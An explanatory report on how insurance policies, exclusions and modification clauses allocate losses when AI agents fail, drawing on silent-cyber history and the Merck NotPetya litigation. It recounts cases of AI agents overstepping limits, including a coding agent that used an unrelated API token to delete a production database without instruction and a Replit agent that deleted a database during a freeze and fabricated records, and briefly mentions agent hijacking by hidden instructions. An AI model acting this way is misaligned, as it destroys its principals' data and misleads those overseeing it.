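# How insurance exclusions and modification clauses allocate losses from AI agent failures

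## How insurance assigns a loss, and what an AI agent failure looks like

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, moving money or changing records, with little or no human approval of each step. When an agent makes a costly mistake, the loss may fall on an insurer, the business that used the agent, the company that built it, or whoever was harmed. Who pays depends largely on the insurance policies and technology companies' sales terms that were agreed before the mistake.

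Few of those policies mention AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk is in policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent AI". The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, which has an interest in the conclusion, but underwriters from established insurers also contributed. Some insurers have begun adding AI exclusions, but most claims will still depend on ordinary insurance law and on wording written for other kinds of accident.

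### First-party and third-party cover

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss, such as the cost of restoring data or income lost while systems are down. Third-party cover, also called liability cover, pays what the policyholder owes to other people. One incident often causes both kinds of loss. A software company whose agent erases a database has to rebuild it and may face claims from customers who relied on it. Those two losses can fall under different policies or different parts of one policy, each with its own requirements and cap.

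Liability policies often include a duty to defend, which obliges the insurer to pay for lawyers when someone sues the policyholder. US courts usually decide whether the duty applies by comparing the allegations in the lawsuit with the policy. If the allegations could fall within the cover, the insurer must fund the defence, even if it later owes nothing towards a judgment. SDV, a law firm that acts for corporate policyholders, writes in *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* that an insurer may have to defend a company accused of negligently designing or deploying an AI system while the parties still dispute whether the insurer must pay damages. Although SDV represents policyholders, its account of how broad the duty is reflects settled law.

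### The order in which a claims handler reads a policy

A claims handler first checks the trigger, the event that a policy requires before the insurer pays. In a general liability policy, the trigger is typically an accident that injures someone or damages property. In a cyber policy, it is often unauthorised access to a computer system. The handler then checks the exclusions, which remove losses that the policy would otherwise cover. Some exclusions have exceptions that restore part of the cover. For example, a property policy may exclude faulty workmanship but still cover a fire that the faulty work starts. The handler next checks the conditions, such as prompt notice of the loss and cooperation with the insurer's investigation. Limits come last because they matter only if the insurer owes something. An endorsement, a document attached to the policy, can change any of these parts.

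In US courts, the policyholder must first prove that its loss fits the trigger, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. English law assigns these two burdens in the same way. Most US states require the policyholder to prove any exception to the exclusion, although a minority leave that burden with the insurer. The rules for conditions vary by state and type of policy. In most US states, an insurer that refuses to pay because of late notice must also show that the delay harmed it. Courts enforce reporting deadlines much more strictly in "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims made against the policyholder during the policy period. Technology, cyber and directors' policies usually take this form for liability claims.

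Where a term appears in a policy can affect who has to prove what. Suppose a cyber policy covers only losses from unauthorised access. The policyholder has to prove that the access was unauthorised, and loses if the evidence is unclear. If the policy instead covers any loss of data but excludes authorised use, the insurer has to prove that the use was authorised. A modification clause limits or ends protection when someone changes the AI system or fails to install a required update. An insurer can draft it as an exclusion or as a condition, and that choice may decide who has to prove what changed. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it. Very little of this law comes from cases about AI agents, but courts have no obvious reason to abandon it when an agent is involved.

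Insurance may pay little even on a covered loss. The policyholder bears the first part of the loss, called the deductible or retention, and cover for lost income often starts only after a waiting period of several hours. A sublimit caps payment for one kind of loss at less than the overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million cyber programme that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. In technology and cyber policies, defence costs usually count towards the limit, so a long lawsuit leaves less money for a settlement.

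### The main policies

General liability is the standard business policy covering injury, property damage and certain other harms to third parties, such as defamation. The injury or damage must come from an "occurrence", which the policy generally defines as an accident. SDV expects insurers to dispute whether harm linked to an AI system is accidental, and policyholders to reply that they neither expected nor intended it.

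Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' financial losses from faulty technology products or services. The US law firm Buchalter (2026) notes that these policies often cover breach of contract claims and typically exclude bodily injury and property damage. A guest on *Understanding Tech E&O Coverage* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Barclay Damon, explains that many policies now also include cyber cover.

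Cyber insurance combines first-party and third-party cover. It commonly pays for investigating an incident, restoring data, replacing lost income and answering claims over exposed information. Many policies require a security failure, which roughly means that an outsider got in or malicious software ran. Some also cover system failures that involve no attacker.

Crime insurance covers money and property lost to theft and some kinds of fraud. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) after criminals impersonated its executives on deepfake video calls and persuaded an employee to transfer the money. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, observes that such a claim could span crime, cyber and social-engineering cover, and that the parties could dispute whether the transfer was voluntary.

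Property insurance pays for physical loss of or damage to buildings and equipment, and usually for income lost as a result. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it, such as a shareholder suit alleging that they misled investors about the company's use of AI.

These policies overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime, depending on which event in the chain is treated as the cause. The policyholder may then be able to claim on several policies, or may find that each insurer says another should pay. SDV describes how, after an injury, the technology insurer could rely on its injury exclusion while the general liability insurer treats the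 claim as a software failure.

### How agents fail

Trout and colleagues sort agent failures into four types. Reliability failures are inconsistent or invented outputs, as when Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy and the airline had to honour it. In an alignment failure, the agent pursues something other than what its developer or user wanted. For example, a coding agent from the software company Replit, told to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and then fabricated about 4,000 records. Security vulnerabilities include hidden instructions that hijack an agent and permissions broader than its task requires. Multi-agent failures arise when agents interact, for example by reinforcing one another's mistakes.

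This taxonomy might be more useful to an engineer than to a claims handler, because standard policies mostly sort losses by the kind of harm and the event that led to it. An alignment failure could lead an agent to delete the user's own files, give a customer ruinous advice or break into another company's systems, and each would raise a different insurance question.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. On Friday, 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those businesses depended on. Some press reports date the deletion to the 25th, but the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, gives the 24th, which fits the founder's timeline.

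PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. Although no one had told it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, which works like a password between programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he had not realised that it could also delete volumes. A single command took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored in the same volume.

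Railway describes the same mechanics. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the request was authenticated and that Railway's API treated it like any other. The token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

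Crane also published the agent's written explanation, which lists the safety rules it had broken and which much of the coverage called a confession. It is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can explain an earlier action fluently whether or not its account matches the process behind that action. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, recommends session logs instead. ServiceNow has a commercial interest here because it sells software for controlling agents, but a claims handler would also want the logs.

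At first the loss looked severe because, Crane wrote, the newest recoverable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He also contacted lawyers.

Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS later recovered all its data. Crane confirmed the recovery in a follow-up post, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they made contact. The damage was therefore a disruption of more than 30 hours, from Friday afternoon until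 the recovery that Crane announced on Sunday, plus the emergency work and whatever business the rental companies lost that weekend. Infosecurity Magazine omits the recovery when it discusses who should pay, which makes the insured loss look larger than it probably was. Crane's original post gives no dollar figure and does not mention insurance.

Nobody broke in, and that is the fact most likely to cause trouble in an insurance claim. The agent had permission to work for PocketOS and used a genuine token, although no one had given it that token for this purpose. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) that whether an incident meets a policy's definition of unauthorised access or security failure could depend on whether it began with valid credentials.

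### Where the loss can come to rest

An incident like this one involves several parties. The developer, here Anthropic, builds the AI model. Cursor built a coding product on that model. Many companies do the same with foundation models, which are general AI models that can support many different products. The deployer, PocketOS, used the agent. The end user is the person who gives the agent its task or otherwise interacts with it, and may be an employee or customer of the deployer. The victims outside PocketOS were the rental businesses and, indirectly, the people waiting for their cars. Railway built no part of the agent, but its API and tokens contributed to the loss, so a lawyer would also examine Railway's role.

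Whoever suffers a loss bears it unless a contract or a rule of law shifts it to someone else. The rental businesses could claim against PocketOS. PocketOS could claim on its insurance or, if a vendor had given it an indemnity (a promise to pay its losses), claim against that vendor. An insurer that pays can try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. Any of these transfers can fail. Rosanes describes the likely dispute, in which the deployer blames the developer's system and the developer answers that the deployer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. The final cost falls on the victim, the deployer, the developer or another vendor, or an insurer, and sometimes several of them share it.

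### A hypothetical $2 million version

PocketOS recovered its data, so a hypothetical version of the incident is needed to show how a large claim would unfold. This version changes only that fact and adds invented figures. An agent with valid credentials deletes the deployer's production database, and the data is never recovered. The total loss is $2 million. Half is the deployer's cost of rebuilding its records and the income it loses while customers cannot use its software. The other half is those customers' lost rentals, refunds and wages for staff who reconstruct bookings by hand. No outsider is involved, nobody is injured and no equipment breaks.

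Permanent loss is a realistic assumption. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Recovery also depended on a hosting company's help in a case reported by Fortune (2026). An engineer, Alexey Grigorev, lost a live website and a database holding years of course data while using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

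The deployer's $1 million is a first-party loss. The customers' $1 million becomes a third-party loss for the deployer only when they claim against it, and the deployer owes them that money only if the law or their subscription contracts make it liable. If those contracts cap its liability at, for example, a few months' fees, the customers may be left with most of their $1 million loss before any insurance is considered.

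## What insurers did about silent cyber

Insurers faced a similar problem in the 2010s, when companies began to claim for cyberattacks and computer failures under policies written for fires, thefts and injuries. Insurers called this problem "silent cyber" and later named silent AI after it. They spent about ten years rewriting their policies to end the uncertainty about coverage. This is the closest precedent for what they may do about AI.

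### Data-breach exclusions in the United States

Many US general liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that drafts forms for insurers. The standard policy covered claims over publishing material that violated someone's privacy. After hackers stole personal data from Sony's online gaming network in 2011, Sony argued that this cover applied to the resulting lawsuits. In February 2014, a New York trial court ruled for the insurer, Zurich, because the hackers, not Sony, had released the data.

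Two months before the ruling, Mintz's *On the 12th Day of Privacy ISO Gave to Me* (2013) reported that ISO had drafted exclusions for such claims. ISO's stated reason was that hacking and data breaches had not been common when it wrote the general liability form. The exclusions took effect in many states on 1 May 2014. The broadest removed cover for any injury or damage arising from access to, or disclosure of, confidential or personal information. A slightly narrower version kept cover for some bodily injuries, which might help a hospital if a patient was harmed because staff could not open a medical record.

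Mondaq's *New mandatory exclusions in standard CGL policies limit coverage for data breaches* connects the exclusions to the Sony dispute and calls them mandatory. But ISO's Ron Beiderman told Insurance Journal (2014) that each insurer could decide whether to use them and that ISO did not know how many did. He also pointed out that ISO already offered separate policies for data breaches. Insurers could therefore remove the risk from one policy and charge for it in another.

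### A regulator's warning and NotPetya

Insurers in Britain came under pressure from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances. It reviewed the industry's cyber exposure in 2015 and 2016, then issued a supervisory statement, *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017). The PRA was concerned that insurers might owe money for losses they had neither priced nor held capital against. It suggested that they charge for the risk and cover it openly, exclude it, or cap what they would pay. An insurer could still include cyber cover at no extra charge, but its board had to confirm that someone had properly assessed the possible losses.

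The statement covered accidents, such as lost data, as well as attacks. It also told insurers to test whether they could survive a cyber event that struck many policyholders at once, including one severe enough to be expected only once in 200 years.

The PRA published the statement on 5 July 2017, eight days after the NotPetya attack. It had already consulted on the policy in 2016, so NotPetya did not prompt it, but the attack soon showed how large the losses could be. Attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company that made the accounting program M.E. Doc and hidden malware in its updates. Companies that did business in Ukraine installed the updates automatically, and the malware spread through their networks to at least 64 countries, including Russia.

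The NotPetya malware infected about 10,000 machines at the US drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. SC Media reported from court documents that the Oreo maker Mondelez lost more than $100 million after the malware reached 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 of its laptops.

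Merck and Mondelez both claimed on property insurance policies that explicitly addressed some cyber losses. Merck's defined physical damage to include the corruption of computer data, and Mondelez's covered damage from malicious code. The insurers relied on war exclusions that did not mention cyberattacks.

### Lloyd's makes its insurers choose

While both companies were suing, the PRA told insurers in a January 2019 letter that they were moving too slowly. The letter, described in Intelligent Insurer's *PRA sets out plans for regulating silent cyber in 2019*, drew on a survey from the previous year, in which insurers had blamed difficult market conditions, pressure from brokers and a lack of historical data. The PRA replied that all of these obstacles could be overcome and asked for an action plan by mid-2019.

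Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of many separate insurers called syndicates, then made the change compulsory for its members. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) announced on 4 July that every policy would have to either expressly cover cyber losses or exclude them. The rule applied to property damage policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability insurance and reinsurance during 2020 and 2021. Like the PRA, Lloyd's included accidents in its definition of cyber risk.

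The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that manage syndicates, drafted wording to help them comply. In *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses*, Davison (2019) introduced four model clauses in November 2019 and stressed that insurers could alter them or use something else. LMA5400 and LMA5401 are for property insurance, and LMA5402 and LMA5403 are for marine.

LMA5400, the *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement*, excludes two kinds of event. A "Cyber Act" is an unauthorised, malicious or criminal act involving a computer system. A "Cyber Incident" is an error in using a computer system or a failure of the system. The clause restores cover for a fire or explosion that results directly from a Cyber Incident, provided no Cyber Act was involved. For example, the policy can pay for damage from a furnace explosion if a technician's mistake crashed the factory's control software,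 but not if a hacker crashed it.

LMA5400 also excludes the loss of data, except when insured equipment suffers physical damage that the policy covers. The insurer will then pay to repair or replace the equipment and copy the data back from a backup, but not to recreate data that has no backup. LMA5401, the *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, contains the same exclusions with no exceptions. The insurance broker BMS warns in *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020) that a company with LMA5401 has no cover for lost data even when an ordinary fire destroys its servers.

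In the hypothetical $2 million deletion, no equipment broke and no backup survived, so a property insurer using either clause would owe nothing for the deployer's rebuilding costs.

The marine clauses, which were meant to provide clarity, differ in how they treat accidents. LMA5402 is the full exclusion. LMA5403, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Marine Cyber Endorsement* (2019), excludes losses from the use of computers "as a means for inflicting harm" and preserves any existing cover when nobody used them for that purpose. BMS, a specialist broker, told its clients that LMA5403 excludes accidents too, which is hard to reconcile with the text.

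Lloyd's never removed silent cyber from every kind of policy. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021) explains that Lloyd's treated directors' and officers' insurance differently because it covers wrongful acts by a company's leaders, whether or not a cyber event is involved. For other kinds of policy, the requirement led to many new clauses. By March 2026, the association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* listed more than 100, including one for motor insurance that excludes certain losses from software updates.

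### The growth of separate cyber policies

The new exclusions left gaps in property cover. BMS points out that the standard property clauses used since 2001 had covered fires and explosions caused by a computer virus. Under LMA5400, a company whose plant burned down after a cyberattack could have no cover unless it bought some elsewhere. BMS cites an attack on a German steel mill in which intruders took over the control systems and caused massive damage.

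Insurers began selling policies to fill these gaps. Some cyber policies expressly covered physical damage, while others paid only after the property insurer had rejected a claim under its cyber exclusion. BMS, which earns money by arranging such cover, acknowledged that some of these products had their own exclusions, often for accidents and lost data.

The Lloyd's requirement gave more businesses a reason to buy standalone cyber policies, which had existed since long before 2019. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) puts annual premiums for standalone cyber insurance at more than $15 billion worldwide.

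### How courts read the old war exclusion

Merck had $1.75 billion of property cover from many insurers, above a $150 million deductible. Several insurers settled early, and the eight left on appeal disputed $699,475,000, just under 40% of the cover. Their policies excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its military forces or its agents. The insurers' cyber consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. The insurers accepted that the attack might not be "warlike" but argued that "hostile" covered any government action showing ill will.

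The trial court ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. It observed that everyone involved knew cyberattacks were becoming more common, yet the insurers had kept virtually the same wording for years. Merck was therefore entitled to assume that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

The Appellate Division upheld that decision on 1 May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required some connection to military action. NotPetya had struck an accounting software company and its civilian customers, so the exclusion did not apply even if a government was responsible.

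The judges also reviewed a century of decisions on similar wording. In a case decided in 1922, two ships had collided in a wartime convoy. They would not have been in the convoy without the war, but bad navigation caused the collision, and the court did not treat it as a war loss. The Appellate Division declined to say which cyberattacks, if any, the exclusion might cover.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to review the case. The remaining insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The Appellate Division's decision remains precedent in New Jersey but does not bind courts elsewhere.

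Mondelez's dispute with Zurich produced no ruling on the exclusion. According to the complaint summarised in Lawfare's *What Mondelez v. Zurich May Reveal About Cyber Insurance*, Zurich rejected the claim in June 2018, withdrew the rejection and later raised new defences. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that the companies settled on 27 October 2022, the day their trial was due to end. Zurich's exclusion used the same phrase about hostile or warlike action, but it also excluded losses caused "directly or indirectly" by such action, regardless of what else contributed (Masters, 2022). No court decided whether that broader language would have changed the result.

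An insurer that relies on an old exclusion to reject a claim for AI losses can expect the policyholder to cite Merck. The case would be less useful against a new exclusion that names AI. In Merck, the Appellate Division distinguished earlier New Jersey decisions that had enforced broad exclusions, because those exclusions were clearly worded. In one of them, the policy excluded any claim "in any way connected with" the policyholder's work in certain New York counties, and the insurer won.

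Old wording can also hurt policyholders. Sony lost because the trial court found that the data theft fell outside its policy's basic coverage, regardless of any exclusion. Merck's policy, by contrast, expressly treated corrupted data as physical damage, so its loss was covered unless the exclusion applied.

### Lloyd's rewrites its exclusions for state-backed attacks

In August 2022, eight months after the trial court's ruling, Lloyd's set requirements for how standalone cyber policies treat government-backed attacks. It feared that an attack intended to disrupt a whole country could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Insurers responded with various clauses. In *State backed cyber attack wordings*, Turk (2024) sorted them into seven types and set rules for each.

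| Type | State-backed attacks the clause excludes | Lloyd's rule for insurance policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them, in war or peace | Permitted |
| 2 | Attacks in a war, and other attacks that significantly impair a state | Permitted |
| 3 | Attacks in a war, and losses inside a state that another attack significantly impairs | Permitted |
| 4 | Losses inside the warring states, and losses inside a state that an attack outside war significantly impairs | Prohibited for policies starting from 1 January 2025 |
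| 5 | Similar to types 2 and 3, but the test for impairment is a state's use of force in response and broad damage to infrastructure | Permitted |
| 6 | Varies, because these clauses did not meet the 2022 requirements but had temporary permission | Permitted until the permission expires |
| 7 | Varies, because the clause does not meet the requirements or the policy has none | Prohibited for policies starting from 1 July 2024 |

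The choice of clause could decide a claim like Merck's. If a government launched a similar attack outside any war and it significantly impaired Ukraine, a type 2 clause would exclude a company's losses everywhere, while a type 3 clause would still cover its computers in New Jersey.

Someone must also establish that a government was behind the attack, and some clauses don't specify how. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) says that insurers using one such clause must explain to Lloyd's how they will handle attribution. The new wording is much more specific than the phrase in Merck's policy, but it still leaves room for dispute over who carried out an attack.

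### Cyber clauses that may already apply to AI

AI agents are software, so exclusions written for cyber losses may already apply to them. In January 2026, the LMA published an annex, *Potential for AI (cyber) exposure in LMA model cyber clauses*, that rates how much AI risk its cyber clauses could leave with insurers. The rating is low for full exclusions such as LMA5401 and LMA5402, medium for LMA5400 and LMA5403, which preserve some cover, and generally high for clauses that expressly grant cyber cover. The LMA expects every part of the cover in standalone cyber policies to apply to at least some AI losses.

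These ratings are a general guide, and the Lloyd's Market Association cautions that the answer in any real claim depends on the facts and the exact policy. LMA5400, for example, defines a computer system to include any software, whoever owns or operates it. An agent's mistake could therefore be a Cyber Incident, and the policy would still cover a resulting fire. But an act only has to be "unauthorised", not malicious, to count as a Cyber Act. If the agent caused the fire by using a credential that nobody had given it for the task, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the database, the insurer could call that a Cyber Act and refuse to pay. The policyholder would reply that the clause was aimed at intruders, and the text supports either argument.

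The annex accompanied a mid-2025 survey of Lloyd's insurers, which drew 144 responses. Respondents thought it plausible that an AI malfunction would take computer systems offline and interrupt a customer's business, but most expected fairly small losses. They were more worried about the cost of professionals giving clients bad advice based on AI, and 58% of those who assessed that scenario thought a claim could exhaust the policy limit. At most 19 people assessed any one scenario, so the percentages are rough. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little information about how customers use AI and have few claims to learn from. Insurers had given the PRA a similar explanation for their slow progress on cyber.

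### Whether AI will follow the same path

Leung and colleagues argue that insurers are dividing over AI much as they did over cyber, with some excluding AI losses and others selling cover for them. ISO released optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026, nearly twelve years after its data-breach exclusions. The law firm Fenwick describes the same shift away from policies that cover AI losses only because nothing excludes them. A few specialist insurers now sell separate AI policies, and Bill Pieroni of DXC, which supplies software to insurers, told Insurance Insider that annual premiums for them could reach $1 billion by 2029.

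Pieroni nevertheless expects silent AI to be "much more profound" than silent cyber, because insurers could "wall [cyber] off". A ransomware attack or data breach is a distinct event that an insurer can define and exclude, but AI often contributes to things a company does anyway, such as advising clients or choosing whom to hire. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, by the insurer Chubb, likewise describes AI as changing existing risks across several kinds of insurance, not simply adding a new one.

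Suppose an accountant relies on an AI system and gives a client bad tax advice. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan suggest that a professional liability insurer may be willing to cover the accountant's failure to notice the mistake, but not a fault in the firm's software, which would usually fall under cyber or technology insurance. The client's single loss could fit both descriptions. Applying a cyber exclusion seldom requires separating an employee's ordinary work from the computer system in this way.

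NotPetya confronted many insurers with silent cyber losses on the same day, but Insurance Insider's sources expect AI claims to build up gradually across several kinds of liability insurance, with no single event forcing insurers to act. Leung and colleagues say such an event is still possible, because if thousands of businesses rely on the same foundation model, one fault could cause losses for all of them. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who has said that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but would struggle to price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many customers at once.

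Competition also discourages insurers from acting. Insurance Insider reported in June 2026 that US insurers were rarely using the AI exclusions available to them, partly because falling liability prices made it harder to reduce customers' cover. The LMA had not produced a model AI exclusion and was waiting for insurers to ask for one. Wording was already available, since *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) had shown LMA members a specimen exclusion for any use of AI by anyone.

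Pieroni's contrast probably overstates how neatly insurers separated cyber from other risks, given the exception for directors' and officers' insurance and the number of clauses they needed. The contrast is strongest for professional and management liability, where AI can be part of almost any decision, and weaker for losses like the one in the PocketOS case. An agent that deletes data or takes down a system causes much the same damage as earlier computer failures, and many property policies already exclude that damage. Insurers may therefore need few new clauses for it.

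Liability insurance is likely to change more slowly. Competition also held insurers back from clarifying their cyber cover, until the PRA pressed them and Lloyd's required them to state whether their policies covered it. If no regulator or marketplace does the same for AI, many liability policies could remain silent about it for years, at least until a large loss makes insurers act.

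## Finding the policy that responds to an agent's loss

An AI exclusion matters only if the policy would otherwise have covered the loss, so the first step is to check what triggers coverage under each policy. The policies most likely to cover an agent's mistake are cyber, technology errors and omissions, and general liability.

### Cyber insurance and agents with valid access

Most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee's theft of company data, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The employee example helps policyholders because it means someone with a valid login can still commit unauthorised access. Some definitions expressly include authorised users who use a system in an unauthorised way. The PocketOS agent arguably did that, but the insurer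 would answer that the agent's token was genuine.

Courts do not appear to have decided this question for an AI agent, but a 2015 ruling by New York's highest court shows how an insurer might argue it. Universal American, a health insurer, lost more than $18 million to medical providers who billed for care they never gave. Its policy covered losses from the fraudulent entry of data into its computer system. The court held that this covered hacking but not false information submitted by authorised users. Modern cyber policies use different wording, but a court could draw the same distinction between breaking into a system and misusing it.

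The policyholder's case is strongest if an outsider hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, because that involves a conventional attacker, and weakest if the agent used only the access it was meant to have. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses, but the agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells AI insurance, told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some losses from agents, but that cases with no conventional attacker are harder.

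Some policies avoid the problem by also covering a "system failure", often defined as an unintentional and unplanned interruption of the policyholder's computer system. This trigger needs no attacker, and it fits a mistaken deletion fairly well. Even so, the wording can let a policyholder down in several ways:

- Some policies list the failures they cover, such as power cuts and programming errors. A valid command from an agent may not be on the list.
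- A database often sits with a hosting company. Some policies treat hosted systems as the policyholder's own, while others cover them only under a separate section for suppliers' failures, often with a sublimit. An insurer could add that the host's equipment never failed.
- The trigger may apply to lost income but not to the cost of recreating data. In the hypothetical $2 million deletion, the deployer's own $1 million loss includes both.

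### What insurers have said about cyber cover

Claims Journal reported in August 2026 that insurers are mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI and adding few exclusions. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself. Beazley said that customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new cover. Greg Eskins of the insurance broker Marsh said underwriters recognise that it is important to keep offering a product that responds to such events.

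QBE gave the most specific answer. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the policy still covers the resulting losses. That should reassure a company worried that an outsider could trick its chatbot into leaking customer records. It is still unclear whether the policy would cover the $2 million deletion, because the dispute would be over whether a conventional cyber incident happened.

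Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that Beazley's cyber and technology policies now expressly address AI-driven attacks. But a criminal using AI to attack a company is a different risk from the company's own agent making a mistake. According to the Reuters report, some insurers may not treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was acting as designed, so a cyber policy might not cover the loss.

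In *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* (Garlick, 2026), Ed Ventham, a broker at Assured Cyber, said that most cyber policies already respond to AI-related security incidents at businesses that use language models. Human supervision may also come to affect coverage, as Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, expected insurers to include supervised AI more readily than fully autonomous agents. These are predictions and press statements, and a court would decide a claim on the policy's wording.

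### Technology policies and the wrongful act

A technology errors and omissions policy usually requires a "wrongful act", which typically means a negligent act, error or omission in the technology products or services that the policyholder provides to others. The deployer in the $2 million case sells software to rental businesses, so those customers' claims that the software failed them fit this trigger well. If a clothing retailer's AI agent deleted its stock records, the retailer could not use the same cover, because it does not provide technology to others.

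An insurer's objection that software cannot commit a wrongful act would be weak, because the policyholder chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how to back up the data. There is also some authority against it. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2025) cites a 2018 federal appeals decision, *Beazley v. ACE*, as suggesting that professional services include mechanical failures with no human error. The paper discusses an exclusion for professional services in general liability policies, but the same reading would help a policyholder whose policy covers those services.

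The policyholder's deliberate choices are less of an obstacle to coverage here than under general liability. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), a man alleged that an online advertising company's software had damaged his computer. The insurer argued that the company had acted intentionally, but a federal appeals court held that an "error" in a technology policy could include an intentional act, as long as it was not intentionally wrongful. On that reasoning, a deployer that deliberately gave an agent broad permissions may still have made a covered error.

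The main gap in technology policies is physical and psychological harm. Their usual exclusion for bodily injury typically extends to emotional distress, mental anguish and humiliation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026). If an agent gives a customer dangerous medical advice, or a chatbot worsens a user's depression, its maker will probably need general liability cover.

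Media liability insurance, which covers publishers against claims such as defamation, sometimes covers emotional harm. Section 230, a US statute, generally protects online platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post, so people who sue platforms tend to base their claims on the product's design. According to Barnes & Thornburg, media insurers generally refuse to cover design claims because these do not allege a publishing mistake.

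### General liability and lost data

General liability insurance covers physical injury to tangible property and the loss of use of tangible property, so it rarely covers lost data. Since 2001, the standard US form has stated that electronic data is not tangible property, and a 2004 revision added an exclusion for damages arising from lost or corrupted data. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion under older wording in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), after customers complained that AOL's software had disrupted their computers.

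A computer that stops working is different because it is tangible. In *Eyeblaster*, the general liability insurer also had to defend the company, since the man alleged that his computer had become unusable. The rental businesses in the $2 million case could try a similar argument, since their cars were undamaged but sat idle while nobody could find the bookings. The insurer would probably defeat it with the data exclusion, because the cars were idle only because data was lost.

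Bodily injury is easier to establish when the harm is physical. Courts disagree about whether purely psychological harm qualifies, and Ryan and colleagues note that some require a physical effect or a medical diagnosis.

### Why Meta's insurers did not have to defend it

Even when someone is injured, general liability cover requires an accident. *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026) is the leading recent decision on what that requirement means for software. On 27 February, Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled that Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children. Individuals had filed about 3,400 complaints, and school districts and local governments about 1,700. Forty-three states had also sued. The complaints generally alleged that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to maximise engagement by exploiting the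 psychological vulnerabilities of young users.

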